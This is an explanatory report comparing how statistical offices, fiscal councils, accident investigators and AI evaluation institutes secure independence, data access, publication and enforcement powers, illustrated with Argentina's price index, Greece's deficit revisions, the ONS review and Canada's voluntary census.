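# What makes statistical and evaluation bodies effective: independence, data access, publication and enforcement powers

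## What statistical and evaluation bodies do, and how to tell whether one is effective

Statistical and evaluation bodies find out facts and report them. A national statistical office measures prices, employment and population. A fiscal council examines whether a government's budget plans are realistic, and an accident investigator works out why an aircraft crashed. Since 2023, a handful of new institutes have tested what the most capable AI models can do. These bodies mostly leave it to others, such as a central bank, a parliament or an airline, to decide what to do about their findings.

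A finding is of little use unless its users believe it, and they can seldom check it. Few users of official data have the resources to verify them, according to the US National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025), so they rely on the agency's reputation. The party that a finding may embarrass also often holds the data. Treasury officials know more about the budget than any fiscal council, however well staffed, so the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2014) calls for the law to guarantee councils access to information. An AI developer, meaning a company that trains and releases the most capable models, likewise controls who may examine its model before release.

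Argentina lost trust in its official statistics in the 2000s. Official inflation figures diverged from independent estimates, slightly at first, but by 2007 private analysts put inflation at up to three times the official rate (Kroese 2025, *Instilling Trust through Statistics*). Investors pulled out money, and policymakers had no reliable numbers. Kroese, chief statistician of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), blames political interference and years of underfunding.

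### Four kinds of body

The national statistical office collects, compiles and publishes a country's official statistics. In almost every country, it is the only government institution whose core function is official statistics, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Handbook on Management and Organization of National Statistical Systems*, though other agencies usually produce some official figures too.

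A fiscal council is a permanent public agency that assesses a government's fiscal plans and performance, in public and free of partisan influence. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 54 in operation at the end of 2024, with staffs ranging from three people to more than 200. The number of councils has more than doubled since 2010, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025).

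Accident investigators establish the causes of crashes so that others can prevent future ones. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the country and issues safety recommendations. Internationally, investigators work under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), the annex requires an investigation authority independent of the aviation authorities and sets a twelve-month target for publishing the final report.

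An AI evaluation body is a public or non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and for the strength of their safeguards. Where it can, it tests them before release (pre-deployment evaluation). The UK government founded the first such state institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and it has lost this access once and regained it. The US Commerce Department's testing unit also began as an AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and had taken the name CAISSI by October 2026. By contrast, the EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, applies the EU's AI Act to developers of general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand information from these developers, evaluate their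 models and fine them.

### Measuring, regulating and dividing the work

That makes the EU AI Office a regulator as well as an evaluator. A regulator makes or applies rules and can penalise those who break them, while a measuring body reports what it finds and leaves others to decide what to do about it. The National Academies say statistical agencies should be separate from any unit that regulates, enforces the law or makes policy, and should not even recommend policies.

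There are two reasons for drawing this line. The first is that people may supply less accurate data if they fear it will be used against them. US statistical agencies pledge to use what they collect only for statistical purposes and never to hand over individual records for administrative, regulatory or judicial use. This rule matters because a firm that expects its survey form to reach a tax inspector has a motive to distort its answers. The second reason is that a regulator may be part of what needs investigating. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains that Congress made the NTSB wholly separate from the Department of Transportation because the department's own rules and operations affect safety, and an accident may expose their faults. Annex 13 serves both purposes by combining independence with a ban on apportioning blame. *Accident Investigators Are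 the Guardians of Public Safety* argues that this combination lets investigators review crucial evidence without undue pressure or fear of recrimination.

The distinction is less clear in practice. The NTSB, for instance, also hears appeals from pilots and mariners when the aviation regulator or the Coast Guard acts against their certificates.

Countries also differ in how many bodies produce official statistics. In centralised systems, such as those of Australia, Canada and Mexico, one office produces most of them. In decentralised systems, ministries and specialist agencies produce a large part; the UN Statistics Division classes the United States and the United Kingdom as partially decentralised. The main office's share of official statistics ranges across countries from nearly all to less than 40 per cent.

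The case for centralising rests largely on credibility. Every statistical unit inside a ministry needs its own protection from the rest of that ministry, where most colleagues do other work and have no particular attachment to statistical principles. A central office needs this protection only once, and the public knows the office by name. However, the UN Statistics Division notes that a unit inside a ministry is closer to the policy work it serves and can partly fill in when the central office fails to deliver. The drawback of having separate units is that two agencies may publish different estimates of the same thing, or fight over authority, data or credit in the same field. The division says in its handbook that "interdepartmental rivalries" inevitably play a part when governments reorganise a statistical system.

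### What the guidance agrees on

The common reference point for official statistics is the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), which lists ten principles. The UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted them in 1992 and the UN Statistical Commission in April 1994, as Statistics Iceland's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* records. The General Assembly endorsed them twenty years later.

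The first principle requires agencies to make official statistics available impartially, because citizens are entitled to public information. The second requires agencies to choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations". They must explain their sources and methods, and may comment in public when someone misuses a figure. They may use surveys or administrative records, which are files that another agency keeps for its own purposes, such as tax or benefit records. Data about individuals and firms must stay confidential and be used only for statistics. The remaining principles cover publishing the laws that govern the system, coordinating among agencies, using international concepts and cooperating across borders.

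The fifth principle permits an agency to use administrative records but does not require anyone to hand them over, and none of the ten promises the agency enough money. Later guidance fills both gaps. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Good Statistical Practice* (2015) adds adequate resources and a right of access to administrative data, and includes the authority to compel respondents among its good practices. European statistical authorities have committed to a code of sixteen principles, which the French statistical office, INSEE, summarises in *The European Statistics Code of Practice* (2020). The code's principles on the institutional environment include professional independence, a mandate for data and adequate resources.

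Most guidance includes these three, and both Kroese and Beerten (2019) name them. Beerten distinguishes the conditions that only government can supply (independence, money and a data mandate) from those that a statistical system largely controls itself (quality, confidentiality and impartiality).

This agreement is some evidence of what works, but weaker evidence than its breadth suggests. Statisticians wrote most of the guidance, borrowing freely from one another, and based it on what experienced people think works. The OECD describes its good practices as indicative and treats none of them as necessary or sufficient on its own. Adopting such principles in law is also a weak sign that a body is effective. In a UN survey, more than 80 per cent of African respondents reported that their law fully incorporated the UN principles, while more than half of respondents in the Americas reported only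 partial incorporation. These answers do not show whether ministers interfere with the figures. Alonso and colleagues' data on fiscal councils have the same limit, since they cover legal arrangements but not how far those arrangements are followed.

### Four features

Disputes about the design of these bodies turn on four features.

Professional independence is the authority of a body's experts to choose methods, content and time of release without political direction. It depends both on what the statute promises and on what happens in practice when a government dislikes a figure. It also depends on funding, because whoever sets the budget can put pressure on a body or weaken it without changing its statute. Kroese cites an estimate that the budget of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has fallen by 22 per cent in real terms since 2010.

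Statistical and evaluation bodies can obtain data by consent or by legal compulsion. Mandated data access is a legal right to obtain data from people, firms or other agencies, who must supply it. Even strong statistical systems seldom use this right with the public. Only a few US federal surveys are mandatory, and most survey data come from people who choose to answer.

Publication rules determine who decides what is published and when, and who sees it first. In some countries, ministers or officials have pre-release access, meaning they see figures before the public does. The OECD recommends that fiscal councils publish their reports free to all, with the underlying data and methods, and formally set release dates for major reports, which makes it harder to hide awkward findings.

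Enforcement powers attach consequences to a finding. The strongest include fines, binding orders and the power to keep a product off the market. A milder form is "comply or explain", a duty to follow a body's finding or state publicly why not. Some governments, for example, must explain to their fiscal council why they have departed from its forecasts. Penalties for refusing to supply data belong under data access. A statistical office may be able to fine a firm for not answering its questionnaire but have no power over a minister who ignores the resulting statistic.

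### Four tests of effectiveness

A body may have all of these features and still do its job badly, so its effectiveness needs to be measured separately, using four tests.

Accuracy is the simplest criterion: a body's findings should, as the OECD says of statistics, "accurately and reliably portray reality". They can be checked against independent estimates or the body's own later revisions. Neglect can make figures as inaccurate as manipulation can. Nigeria went 20 years without updating the base of its national accounts and then, Kroese reports, announced that its economy was almost 60 per cent larger than earlier estimates.

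The next test is whether users believe the figures, which the OECD calls credibility. Credibility does not always match accuracy. Beerten warns that the perception of political influence can damage trust even in figures that nobody has interfered with. Argentina's case suggests that users can also keep trusting figures after they become inaccurate, since the early discrepancies were small and credibility collapsed only once they had grown.

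A body's effect on decisions is harder to observe. The OECD describes fiscal councils' influence as persuasive rather than coercive. The NTSB's influence is much the same. It has no authority to regulate, so it depends, according to TR News, on its reputation for timely, accurate work and realistic recommendations. Alonso and colleagues describe how a council might influence a budget by exposing pre-election spending sprees, making imprudent promises more damaging to a government's reputation, and feeding its own forecasts into the budget process. The IMF finds a positive link between robust fiscal rules and effective councils, but this does not by itself show that councils changed decisions, because a government already committed to fiscal discipline might well create both.

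The last test is whether the body can withstand pressure. An effective body keeps its director, budget, access to data and freedom to publish after it reports an unwelcome finding. An office that stays open by publishing the numbers a minister prefers fails this test.

The UK's Labour Force Survey, the source of the country's employment estimates, shows how a statistical body can do well enough on survival under pressure but fail on accuracy. The survey's response rate fell below 15 per cent in 2023, according to Kroese, and the statistics office stopped official releases for a time because it had no estimates accurate enough to publish. Kroese attributes the problem to people's reluctance to answer surveys, and nothing in his account suggests that a minister put pressure on the statisticians.

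### Five positions

People who accept all four tests still disagree about which feature does most to meet them. Some put legal independence first, because no other safeguard lasts if a government can dismiss the statistician or dictate the method. Georgiou goes furthest, arguing in *The production of official statistics needs to be a separate branch* that official statistics should sit outside the executive. Others put a legal right to data first, because an independent body without data has nothing to report. A third group favours publication, since a credible public finding harms those responsible for bad conduct even when the body cannot punish them. Supporters of enforcement powers reply that governments and firms can endure embarrassment, and that findings need consequences. The fifth position, which matters most for AI, favours access by the developers' consent, because willing firms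 may share more, and sooner, than a statute could force them to.

They disagree about facts as much as principles. One question is whether legal independence holds when a government badly wants a different number. Another is whether bodies without hard powers lose their data, staff and standing to rival agencies that have them. They also disagree about whether a power to punish would make those who supply the data less candid, or would only make them deliver it on time. A final question is how many of the answers, if they come mostly from price indices, budgets and plane crashes, hold for a body that can examine an AI model only with its developer's agreement.

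## The case for legal independence

When voters and lenders judge a government by a statistic, the government benefits if the statistic looks good. Voters and lenders know this, so they discount good news from an office that ministers control. People who prioritize legal independence conclude that users will believe statistics only from an office the government cannot direct. Their argument applies even if every minister is honest, because users cannot tell whether a minister who could have interfered did so.

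The UK debated legal independence at length before passing a general statistics law in 2007. The Statistics Commission, a watchdog that the government set up in 2000 without statutory powers, made the fullest case for it in *Legislation to build trust in statistics* (2004). The Commission observed that ministers may see their department's statistics as by them, for them and about them. Ministers authorise and fund the collection, use the results, and have their performance measured by them. Critics worried about political influence over which statistics to collect, how to define them, and when and in what form to publish them, though few accused ministers of changing figures. A minister can change what the public learns without altering any figures, for example by dropping an awkward survey or choosing a more favourable definition.

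In 2000 the government tried to secure independence without a law, through a policy framework and a code of practice. Ministers decided where the code applied, so it covered the quarterly figures on hospital waiting lists but not the monthly ones. Departments had no duty to answer the Commission's questions, and the Commission listed several cases, including the 2001 census count in Westminster, in which it thought they had withheld information. A policy paper also belongs to the administration that wrote it, whereas a statute expresses the will of Parliament and binds later ministers until it is repealed. The Commission added that a law would protect ministers too, by clearing them of the suspicion that they had influenced the figures.

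The evidence for this case was thin. The Commission conceded that objective evidence on public trust was "elusive", and relied on government papers, parliamentary reports and hostile press coverage. It noted that almost every other developed country had a statistics act, but did not show that people in those countries trusted official figures more.

### The clauses

In *NSO Governance for Better Justice Data*, Pell, Garr and colleagues divide independence into institutional, personal, financial and functional kinds. A law can be strong on one kind and omit another, so its clauses are worth examining separately.

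How the head of a statistical office is appointed determines whether they owe the job to a minister. Prévost (2019), in *Measuring the formal and informal independence of National Statistical Offices*, contrasts open competitions in Norway and Denmark with Canada, where a chief statistician resigned on a Friday afternoon and the government named a successor on Monday morning. In the United States, the director of the Census Bureau must by law have experience managing large organisations and working with statistical data, and the Senate must approve the president's choice. British practice leaves more to the prime minister. The King appointed André Loranger as National Statistician in September 2026 on the prime minister's advice, according to the Cabinet Office's *André Loranger appointed as new United Kingdom National Statistician* (2026).

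A fixed term means that the head of a statistical body need not please a minister to stay in post. The US census director serves five years and the commissioner of labor statistics four. But a term protects little if the government can end it early at will, so the grounds for dismissal matter as much as the length. The president must give both houses of Congress written reasons at least 60 days before removing the census director. The labor commissioner's statute has no such requirement, and President Trump dismissed the commissioner in August 2025. Weak contracts are common elsewhere. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Legislation* (2018), which draws partly on peer reviews of national systems, lists the chief statistician's contract status among the typical shortcomings of statistics laws.

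Of the legal provisions for independence, authority over methods and releases affects the figures most directly. Pell and colleagues explain that under the European code of practice, a legislature may decide what data to collect, but the head of the office alone decides on methods, standards and procedures, and on the content and timing of releases. Prévost makes the same distinction. He argues that sharing control of the work programme with outsiders is easy to defend, because they know which statistics they need, but that sharing control of methods, as Canada's 2017 act does, invites interference.

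American law takes a similar position, first in a statute and then in a regulation. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, part of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, requires statistical agencies to produce relevant and timely information, to be credible and accurate, to be objective, and to protect the confidentiality of what people tell them. It also requires their parent departments to support them in these duties. In October 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, part of the Executive Office of the President, set out the details in the Trust Regulation, which requires departments to leave decisions on methods, content and release dates to their statistical agencies. The regulation is more specific than the statute but easier to undo, because the office can amend it without a vote in Congress. It does not limit the president's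 power to dismiss an agency's head.

Another clause sets the office's place in government. A unit inside a ministry is in a weak position to demand records from that ministry, and its head ranks below the officials who hold them. An office under a minister but outside the department has more freedom, one under the head of government has more standing to obtain data, and one that answers to parliament is furthest from the executive. Many laws add a board or council. Some councils only advise, while others also monitor the office and may report on any issue they consider important. When Prévost compared the laws, New Zealand had no council and Canada's was almost invisible.

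The UK's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority, an independent statutory body that reports directly to the UK's parliaments and assembly. The Act relies heavily on the authority's board, which must promote and safeguard official statistics across government. Two executives serve on the board: the National Statistician, who by convention also ran the Office for National Statistics (ONS), and the Director General for Regulation, whose staff check figures against a statutory code. If a series falls short, the authority can publicly withdraw its quality label. Prévost writes that the press has reported such withdrawals with "gusto".

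Parliament departed from the Statistics Commission's advice in two ways. The Commission wanted a watchdog separate from the ONS, and had considered and rejected merging the two, but the Act put both under one board. The Commission also thought ministers should not normally see figures before the public did. The Act kept pre-release access out of the statutory code and let ministers write the rules on it.

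Almost every law leaves budgets unprotected. The Commission accepted that ministers would continue to decide how much to spend on statistics, and counted those decisions among the most crucial. The European code does not require financial independence either, although Pell and colleagues call freedom from budget pressure paramount. UNECE lists limited influence over resources as another common weakness. Prévost names budgetary discretion as part of formal independence but does not score it.

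### How the laws compare

Prévost read the statistics laws and official websites of the OECD countries and gave each national statistical office two scores out of 100. The formal score covers legal provisions: a mention of independence or a close synonym (15 points), the office's place in government (15), the appointment and protection of its head (20), authority over professional matters (20), a right to other agencies' data (15) and a statistical council (15). The informal score covers practices the law usually doesn't protect: codes of practice, quality checks, a published release calendar, limits on pre-release access, and how visible the council is. For the United States, he scored only the Census Bureau.

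| Country | Formal independence | Informal independence |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 95 | 90 |
| Italy | 92.5 | 93.75 |
| Austria | 85 | 53.3 |
| Hungary | 82.5 | 78.75 |
| United Kingdom | 52.5 | 75 |
| France | 40 | 83.75 |
| Canada | 40 | 57.05 |
| United States (Census Bureau) | 27.5 | 51.6 |
| Germany | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| Japan | 17.5 | 10 |
| Mean of all countries | 60.85 | 67.43 |

Greece ranks first and Germany second from bottom, which is odd if the most trusted offices are expected to have the strongest laws. Prévost attributes this to history. Greece rebuilt its system after a scandal and adopted every current best practice "in an almost overdone manner". The formerly communist countries also score well, because they had to start afresh and had European help. Countries with long statistical traditions, such as France, Belgium and Germany, faced less pressure to rewrite their laws.

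Strong statutes therefore tend to follow a failure or a fresh start, so a simple correlation between legal score and accuracy would be weak evidence of what the law achieves. Germany's low score could mean that professional custom protects independence in place of a statute, or that no government has yet wanted different figures badly enough to test that custom. Prévost acknowledges that his scores do not show what happens in practice, a limitation they share with other surveys of legal provisions.

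He also distinguishes independence as protection from independence as capacity. A secure term protects the head of an office from interference, while a right to demand another department's records expands what the office can do. The advocates' two favourite cases differ on this point, since Argentina's statisticians lost their protection while Greece's had never had the capacity.

### Argentina's price index

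Inflation in Argentina rose above 12 per cent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) reports that government officials tried to identify the shops that the statisticians sampled. An official who knows which shops are sampled can press them to hold their prices down. In January 2007 the government took direct control of the statistics institute, INDEC, and dismissed the people who calculated and published the consumer price index.

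When private economists and some provinces published their own, higher estimates of inflation, the Argentine government replied that the samples were small and unrepresentative. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, addressed this objection by using a far larger sample and comparing Argentina with Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the price of every product on sale on supermarket websites in the five countries each day, on average more than 20,000 products per retailer.

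He built the index much as a statistical office would. For each product, he divided the day's price by the previous day's. He took the geometric mean of these ratios within a category, such as milk, and multiplied the daily means together to get the category's index. He then averaged the categories using the official weights, except in Venezuela, where he could not match products to official categories. He compared the result with the official figures for the same goods, which were food, drink and household products. These goods make up almost half of Argentina's consumer price index by weight.

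In the other four countries, the online and official figures agreed closely. Average annual inflation in Chile was 3.00 per cent online and 3.19 per cent in the official series, and in Venezuela the figures were 27.43 and 29.38 per cent. In Argentina, inflation averaged 20.14 per cent online and 8.38 per cent in the official series. Over three and a half years, Argentina's online index more than doubled while the official one rose by 35 per cent.

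Cavallo looked for innocent explanations for the gap. He repeated the exercise with a second, online-only supermarket that served richer customers, and found the same gap. In case INDEC was using only goods under price controls, he built an index from those, and it also rose far faster than the official one. He then copied the official basket of basic foods, which the government used to measure extreme poverty. Its cost rose by 91 per cent online and 31 per cent officially. In March 2008, when striking farmers blocked roads and food ran short, the online cost of this basket jumped while the official cost barely moved.

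Argentina's official and online inflation rates rose and fell together, and an index that grows at a third of the online rate closely matches the official one. Cavallo infers that somebody probably manipulated the official index by scaling down the total at the end of the calculation, which only a handful of people saw, and left the thousands of individual prices alone.

The false index distorted other statistics. Using online prices, Cavallo estimated that 6.69 per cent of the population lived in extreme poverty, compared with the official figure of 2.5 per cent. The government did not correct the index. In February 2011 it sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with prison if they kept publishing their own estimates. Seven provinces later announced they would stop publishing theirs.

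Cavallo's main index for each country uses prices from one retailer in one city, which makes it unreliable from month to month. That weakness cannot explain a gap that grew for more than three years and also appeared with a different retailer, different goods and a different basket. The study is strong evidence that political control corrupted the official index, but weaker evidence that a better statute would have protected it, since a government prepared to dismiss its price statisticians and threaten economists with jail might have ignored the statute too.

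### Greece's deficit

Before 2010 the Greek statistical service was part of the finance ministry and, as Prévost notes, had no power to demand crucial data from it. The ministry whose borrowing the figures measured therefore controlled both the statisticians and the records they needed.

In spring 2009 Greece told Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, to expect a deficit of 3.7 per cent of GDP for that year. Greece raised the figure to 12.5 per cent in October, after an election brought in a new government. It reported 13.6 per cent in April 2010 and 15.4 per cent that November.

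Concealment explains only part of this rise. The 3.7 per cent figure was a forecast made early in the year, the economy then shrank, and a new government has a motive to publish bad news while it can blame its predecessor. The 2008 deficit is a better test of concealment because the year was over when Greece first reported it. The reported figure rose from 5.0 to 7.7 per cent in October 2009, and to 9.4 per cent in November 2010.

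In March 2010 the Greek parliament passed Law 3832, which replaced the old service with the Hellenic Statistical Authority (ELSTAT), an independent body outside the finance ministry that answered to parliament. Andreas Georgiou, a former deputy chief of the IMF's statistics department, took charge that summer, and ELSTAT published the November figures under his leadership. Part of the final increase came from counting loss-making public corporations as part of government, which European accounting rules required. Greek prosecutors later charged Georgiou over the revision. Greece continued to strengthen the system. Its prime minister signed a Commitment on Confidence in Statistics with a European commissioner in 2012, parliament later amended the law, and an open competition chose the next head in 2015.

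Advocates of independence point out that Greece's statistical office published its worst figure for 2009 only after it had left the ministry. In the year the office left, however, Eurostat also gained stronger powers to inspect national accounts, and Greece came to depend on emergency loans from lenders who insisted on reliable figures. The law gave the statisticians freedom to publish the figure, but outside pressure may have mattered as much.

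### Independence and competence at the ONS

Neither case addresses the objection that an office free from ministers can still do its work badly. Evidence for this objection comes from the UK, where Sir Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, reviewed the performance and culture of the ONS after a run of errors in economic statistics. He interviewed more than 65 people, including most of the office's senior staff, and met another 150 staff in groups. Devereux (2025), in *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025*, concluded that most of the well-known problems resulted from the office's own performance.

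Devereux found three related faults. Leaders had pursued new methods and politically topical work at the expense of the duller task of producing core economic statistics. Planning was weak. Teams described a gap between their tasks and their resources, and many staff thought the latest budget round had come close to "equal shares of misery". Senior managers were also reluctant to hear bad news. Some accused those who gave warnings of lacking accountability, a charge Devereux thought unfounded, and many experienced leaders left.

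These faults led to errors in the trade statistics and the producer price index. Staff had reported a weakness in the trade software as a quality risk, but nobody fixed it before it caused a mistake. The code for the producer price index, which tracks the prices that manufacturers charge, did not match the agreed method, and the older, poorly documented programming language made the mismatch harder to notice. Budget decisions also worsened the problems with the Labour Force Survey. Because the ONS had underspent in 2021–22, it let some teams exceed their allocations the next year, then found that they had spent too much and cut budgets across the organisation. With fewer interviewers, it dropped the extra sample it had added during the pandemic, and in October 2023 it suspended the survey's results.

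Money was short in some areas, but in the 2021 spending round the ONS won substantial ring-fenced funding for three programmes. The most expensive, a data-linking service that cost £178 million, produced some groundbreaking work but attracted few government analysts outside the ONS. Devereux blames the leadership's choices about what funding to request and how to spend it.

The legal design played a part in how long this lasted. Because ministers do not direct the ONS, the board of the UK Statistics Authority is the main check on its performance, and the board depends on the ONS for accurate information. If managers resist bad news, the board is likely to get it late. Devereux reports that board members did voice concerns, but says that stronger, earlier intervention might have brought the change of direction sooner.

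Defenders of independence point out that Devereux's account contains no minister who dictated a method or held back a release, and they argue that a minister with more power over the ONS would not have found the faulty code. Devereux is reluctant to conclude that the 2007 model cannot work because, he says, it worked well before. He most wants to change the arrangement that made one person both the country's leading statistician and the manager of a large operation, and he recommends separating the two jobs, at least for a time. The Statistics Commission had considered the same split in 2004 and advised against writing such matters into law, so that management could adapt to circumstances. On this reading, the weak point was a convention that had grown up around the Act, and the government could change it without changing the clauses that keep ministers away from the figures.

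Another answer is that independence was always meant to be combined with other safeguards. Pell and colleagues pair it with accountability and transparency, which in Europe include peer reviews, expert boards and duties to report. The Royal Statistical Society (2026), whose campaign for a UK statistics act dates from 1990, wrote to Loranger in November 2026 that it would soon publish recommendations on subjects including governance and parliamentary accountability. The UK's errors became public, and the statistics regulator required the ONS to publish an improvement plan, whereas Argentina's government defended its index for years and threatened those who contradicted it.

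These answers show that the ONS's failures are no reason to return control of the figures to ministers. But they also mean that legal independence secures only part of what makes an office effective, and that the rest depends on a board willing to act. The UK's board was already responsible for accuracy, and serious errors still accumulated.

The government has accepted the diagnosis. In July 2025 it began recruiting a separate permanent secretary to run the ONS from among serving senior civil servants (Cabinet Office, 2025). In their joint response to Devereux, the UK Statistics Authority and the Cabinet Office expected to change the primary legislation to give the ONS more suitable governance. Parliament's Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee added its own criticism in September 2026. The committee's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026)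 reports that the authority accepted all of this criticism, including the conclusion that organisational culture was a significant factor, and agreed with the government to revisit the leadership structure over the coming months.

If nobody can be found to combine the jobs of National Statistician and head of the ONS again, Devereux would have someone else run the ONS and make the National Statistician chair of the authority, with oversight of the regulator. An expert would then be responsible for judging the quality of the figures without also managing their production, and ministers would have no more say over the figures than they do now.

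## The case for a legal right to data

Statisticians whom no minister can dismiss still depend on others for data. Firms hold records of their sales, the tax authority of people's earnings, and the finance ministry of government borrowing. If these holders are free to refuse, they decide which facts the statistical office can report. A ministry can hide a bad figure without falsifying it or pressuring anyone, by sending the file late, leaving out a table, or claiming that its records do not suit the purpose. The statisticians may then work honestly with what they receive and still publish a misleading total. People who prioritise a legal right to data conclude that an independent office without one can only repeat what others choose to tell it. Greece's statistical service had no such right before 2010.

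The case for a legal right to data holds even when everyone acts in good faith. People who agree to answer a survey may differ from those who refuse, so the results can mislead. A firm that shares its records voluntarily can change its mind or replace the computer system that produced them, breaking a series that took years to build. Other data holders would like to help but fear breaching a duty of confidence to their customers. A statute can make the disclosure lawful, which a voluntary agreement between a statistical office and a firm cannot do.

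### Three routes to data

A compulsory survey obliges households or firms to answer, as a population census does in most countries. The office writes the questions, so it can ask exactly what it wants to know, and it can draw a representative sample. Answering takes time, and chasing those who don't respond is expensive. Compulsion also offends people who regard their income or living arrangements as private, and they complain to politicians.

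With administrative data, people do not have to fill in a questionnaire, because another agency has already collected the information. Tax and benefit files cover nearly everyone they apply to and cost little to copy. However, the agency designed them for its own work. A payroll record shows who has a job, but not whether someone without one is looking for work, which determines whether that person counts as unemployed. A change in benefit rules can also alter the figures suddenly, even when people's circumstances have not changed.

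Businesses collect data as a by-product of their work, such as records of checkout sales, card payments and mobile phone traffic. These data can be more detailed than any survey and available sooner. Cavallo could measure Argentine prices without anyone's permission because supermarkets displayed them online, but no supermarket website shows how much of each product customers bought. A statistical office needs the firm's own records to measure that, and these cover only the firm's customers and may be regarded by the firm as a trade secret. AI models are also privately owned, and the EU AI Office already has powers to demand information about them.

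### What an office may demand

The UK's *Digital Economy Act 2017* amended the statistics law of 2007 so that the UK Statistics Authority could demand records. A holder's duty depends on what kind of body it is. Government departments, the Bank of England and two financial regulators have the weakest duty. The authority writes to them with its reasons and a deadline, and they must reply in writing with either a date for handing over the information or an explanation of why they will not. If a department refuses, fails to answer or takes too long, the authority may lay the request and any reply before Parliament or the relevant devolved legislature. The Act provides no fine, so the only risk to a department that refuses is embarrassment.

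Businesses, charities and public authorities outside the Crown, such as local councils, must comply with a notice. Anyone who ignores one without a reasonable excuse, or who knowingly or recklessly supplies false information, commits an offence and faces a fine. If a company commits the offence, directors who consented to it are also guilty. The Act exempts small and micro businesses. Data holders also need not comply if doing so might prejudice national security or would break data protection law.

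A notice to a council or a firm can require repeated deliveries of data over a period, specify the format, and require the supplier to consult the authority before changing the systems that produce the data. But the authority may use the information only for its own functions, and it needs the supplier's consent before passing personal information to outside researchers. Under the Act, supplying data in this way does not breach any duty of confidence. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve a draft of the principles for using these powers before the authority could publish them.

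The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3018* (2024) covers administrative and private records across the member states. Public bodies must give national statistical offices free access to the administrative data they need, promptly and in enough detail. Public bodies must also involve the statisticians when designing, developing or closing a database. Statistics Poland's *Amendment of Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European statistics* (2026) notes that a 2015 amendment had already strengthened professional independence and access to administrative data. The 2024 regulation added a full procedure for private data.

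A statistical office may ask a private firm only for data that are strictly necessary for European statistics. It must also show either that it cannot get the data another way or that reusing them would considerably reduce the reporting burden. Its request must specify the data, the statistical need, the timetable and the practical arrangements. The office and the firm then negotiate. If they reach no agreement within three months, or if the firm breaks the agreement, the office may send a second request, which the firm must comply with.

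Eurostat can make such requests itself, for instance to firms that operate across the whole EU. If negotiation fails, the European Commission may order the firm to supply the data, with a deadline of at least 15 days. A firm that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine of up to €25,000, or up to €50,000 if it offends again within three years. Member states decide how to enforce requests from national offices. Statisticians may use the data only for statistics, must protect trade secrets, and may not share the data outside the European statistical system unless the firm agrees. Firms supply the data free, although a government may pay for special processing.

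American law is looser and covers only government records. Title 44 of the U.S. Code requires the head of every federal agency to make the agency's data available, "to the extent practicable", to any statistical agency that requests it to develop evidence. Lawyers call this a presumption because the agency must share unless it has a legal reason not to, such as a statute that forbids sharing and leaves no discretion. Tax law, for example, stops some statistical agencies from sharing tax data even with one another. The provision contains no penalty for an agency that refuses. Congress left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, which must write regulations that require timely supply, list the statutes that exempt an agency, and set out a transparent procedure for requests.

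### How refusals distort an average

When some people in a sample do not answer, statisticians can calculate an average only from those who do. How far this average departs from the true one depends on two things: how many people are missing and how much they differ from the rest. Let r be the response rate, written as a fraction. The true mean for the whole sample is r times the mean of the respondents plus (1 − r) times the mean of the non-respondents. Subtracting this from the mean of the respondents gives the error, which statisticians call non-response bias:

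bias = (1 − r) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)

Suppose households that answer a survey earn $10,000 a year more on average than households that do not. At a response rate of 94 per cent, the survey overstates average income by 0.06 × $10,000, or $600. At 69 per cent, it overstates it by 0.31 × $10,000, or $3,100.

This formula does not include the sample size. Sending out more questionnaires reduces the random error that comes from asking only some people, but it does not reduce the bias. A very large survey with a poor response can therefore give a precise but wrong answer.

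A low response rate causes no bias if the people who refuse resemble those who answer, because the second term is then zero. The gap may also shrink as response falls, because the 31 per cent who decline a voluntary survey will include many people who are merely busy, whereas the 6 per cent who evade a compulsory one may be unusual. But for the bias in the example to stay at $600, the gap would have to shrink from $10,000 to less than $2,000.

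Statisticians can seldom calculate non-response bias, because they do not know what the non-respondents would have said. They reduce it by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, such as young men or tenants. To do so, they need reliable totals for each group, which usually come from a compulsory census or administrative records. So a country that made every survey voluntary, including the census, would also lose one of its best means of correcting them.

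### Canada's voluntary census

Until 2006 a sample of Canadian households had to complete a long census form with detailed questions on subjects such as income, work and immigration. For 2011 the government replaced it with the voluntary National Household Survey. Munir Sheikh, then chief statistician, resigned in July 2010 and said publicly that a voluntary survey could not substitute for a compulsory census.

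When its household survey became voluntary, Statistics Canada, the national statistical office, kept the content it had planned for a compulsory form. Its *National Household Survey* (2012) records that planners expected a response rate of 94 per cent, the same as in 2006, if the form stayed compulsory, and 50 per cent if it became voluntary. To compensate, the office sent the survey to one household in three instead of one in five, according to *Lessons from North of the Border* (2013), a post by The Census Project, an American group that campaigns for the census. About 3.1 million households replied, up from about 2.3 million in 2006.

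The response rate was higher than forecast but far below 94 per cent. Statistics Canada's *National Household Survey* tables give a national rate of 68.6 per cent, or 77.2 per cent after weighting to account for the office following up only a subsample of non-respondents. The weighted rate is the better one to use in the formula, and with the hypothetical gap of $10,000 it implies a bias of $2,280, still almost four times as large as in 2006.

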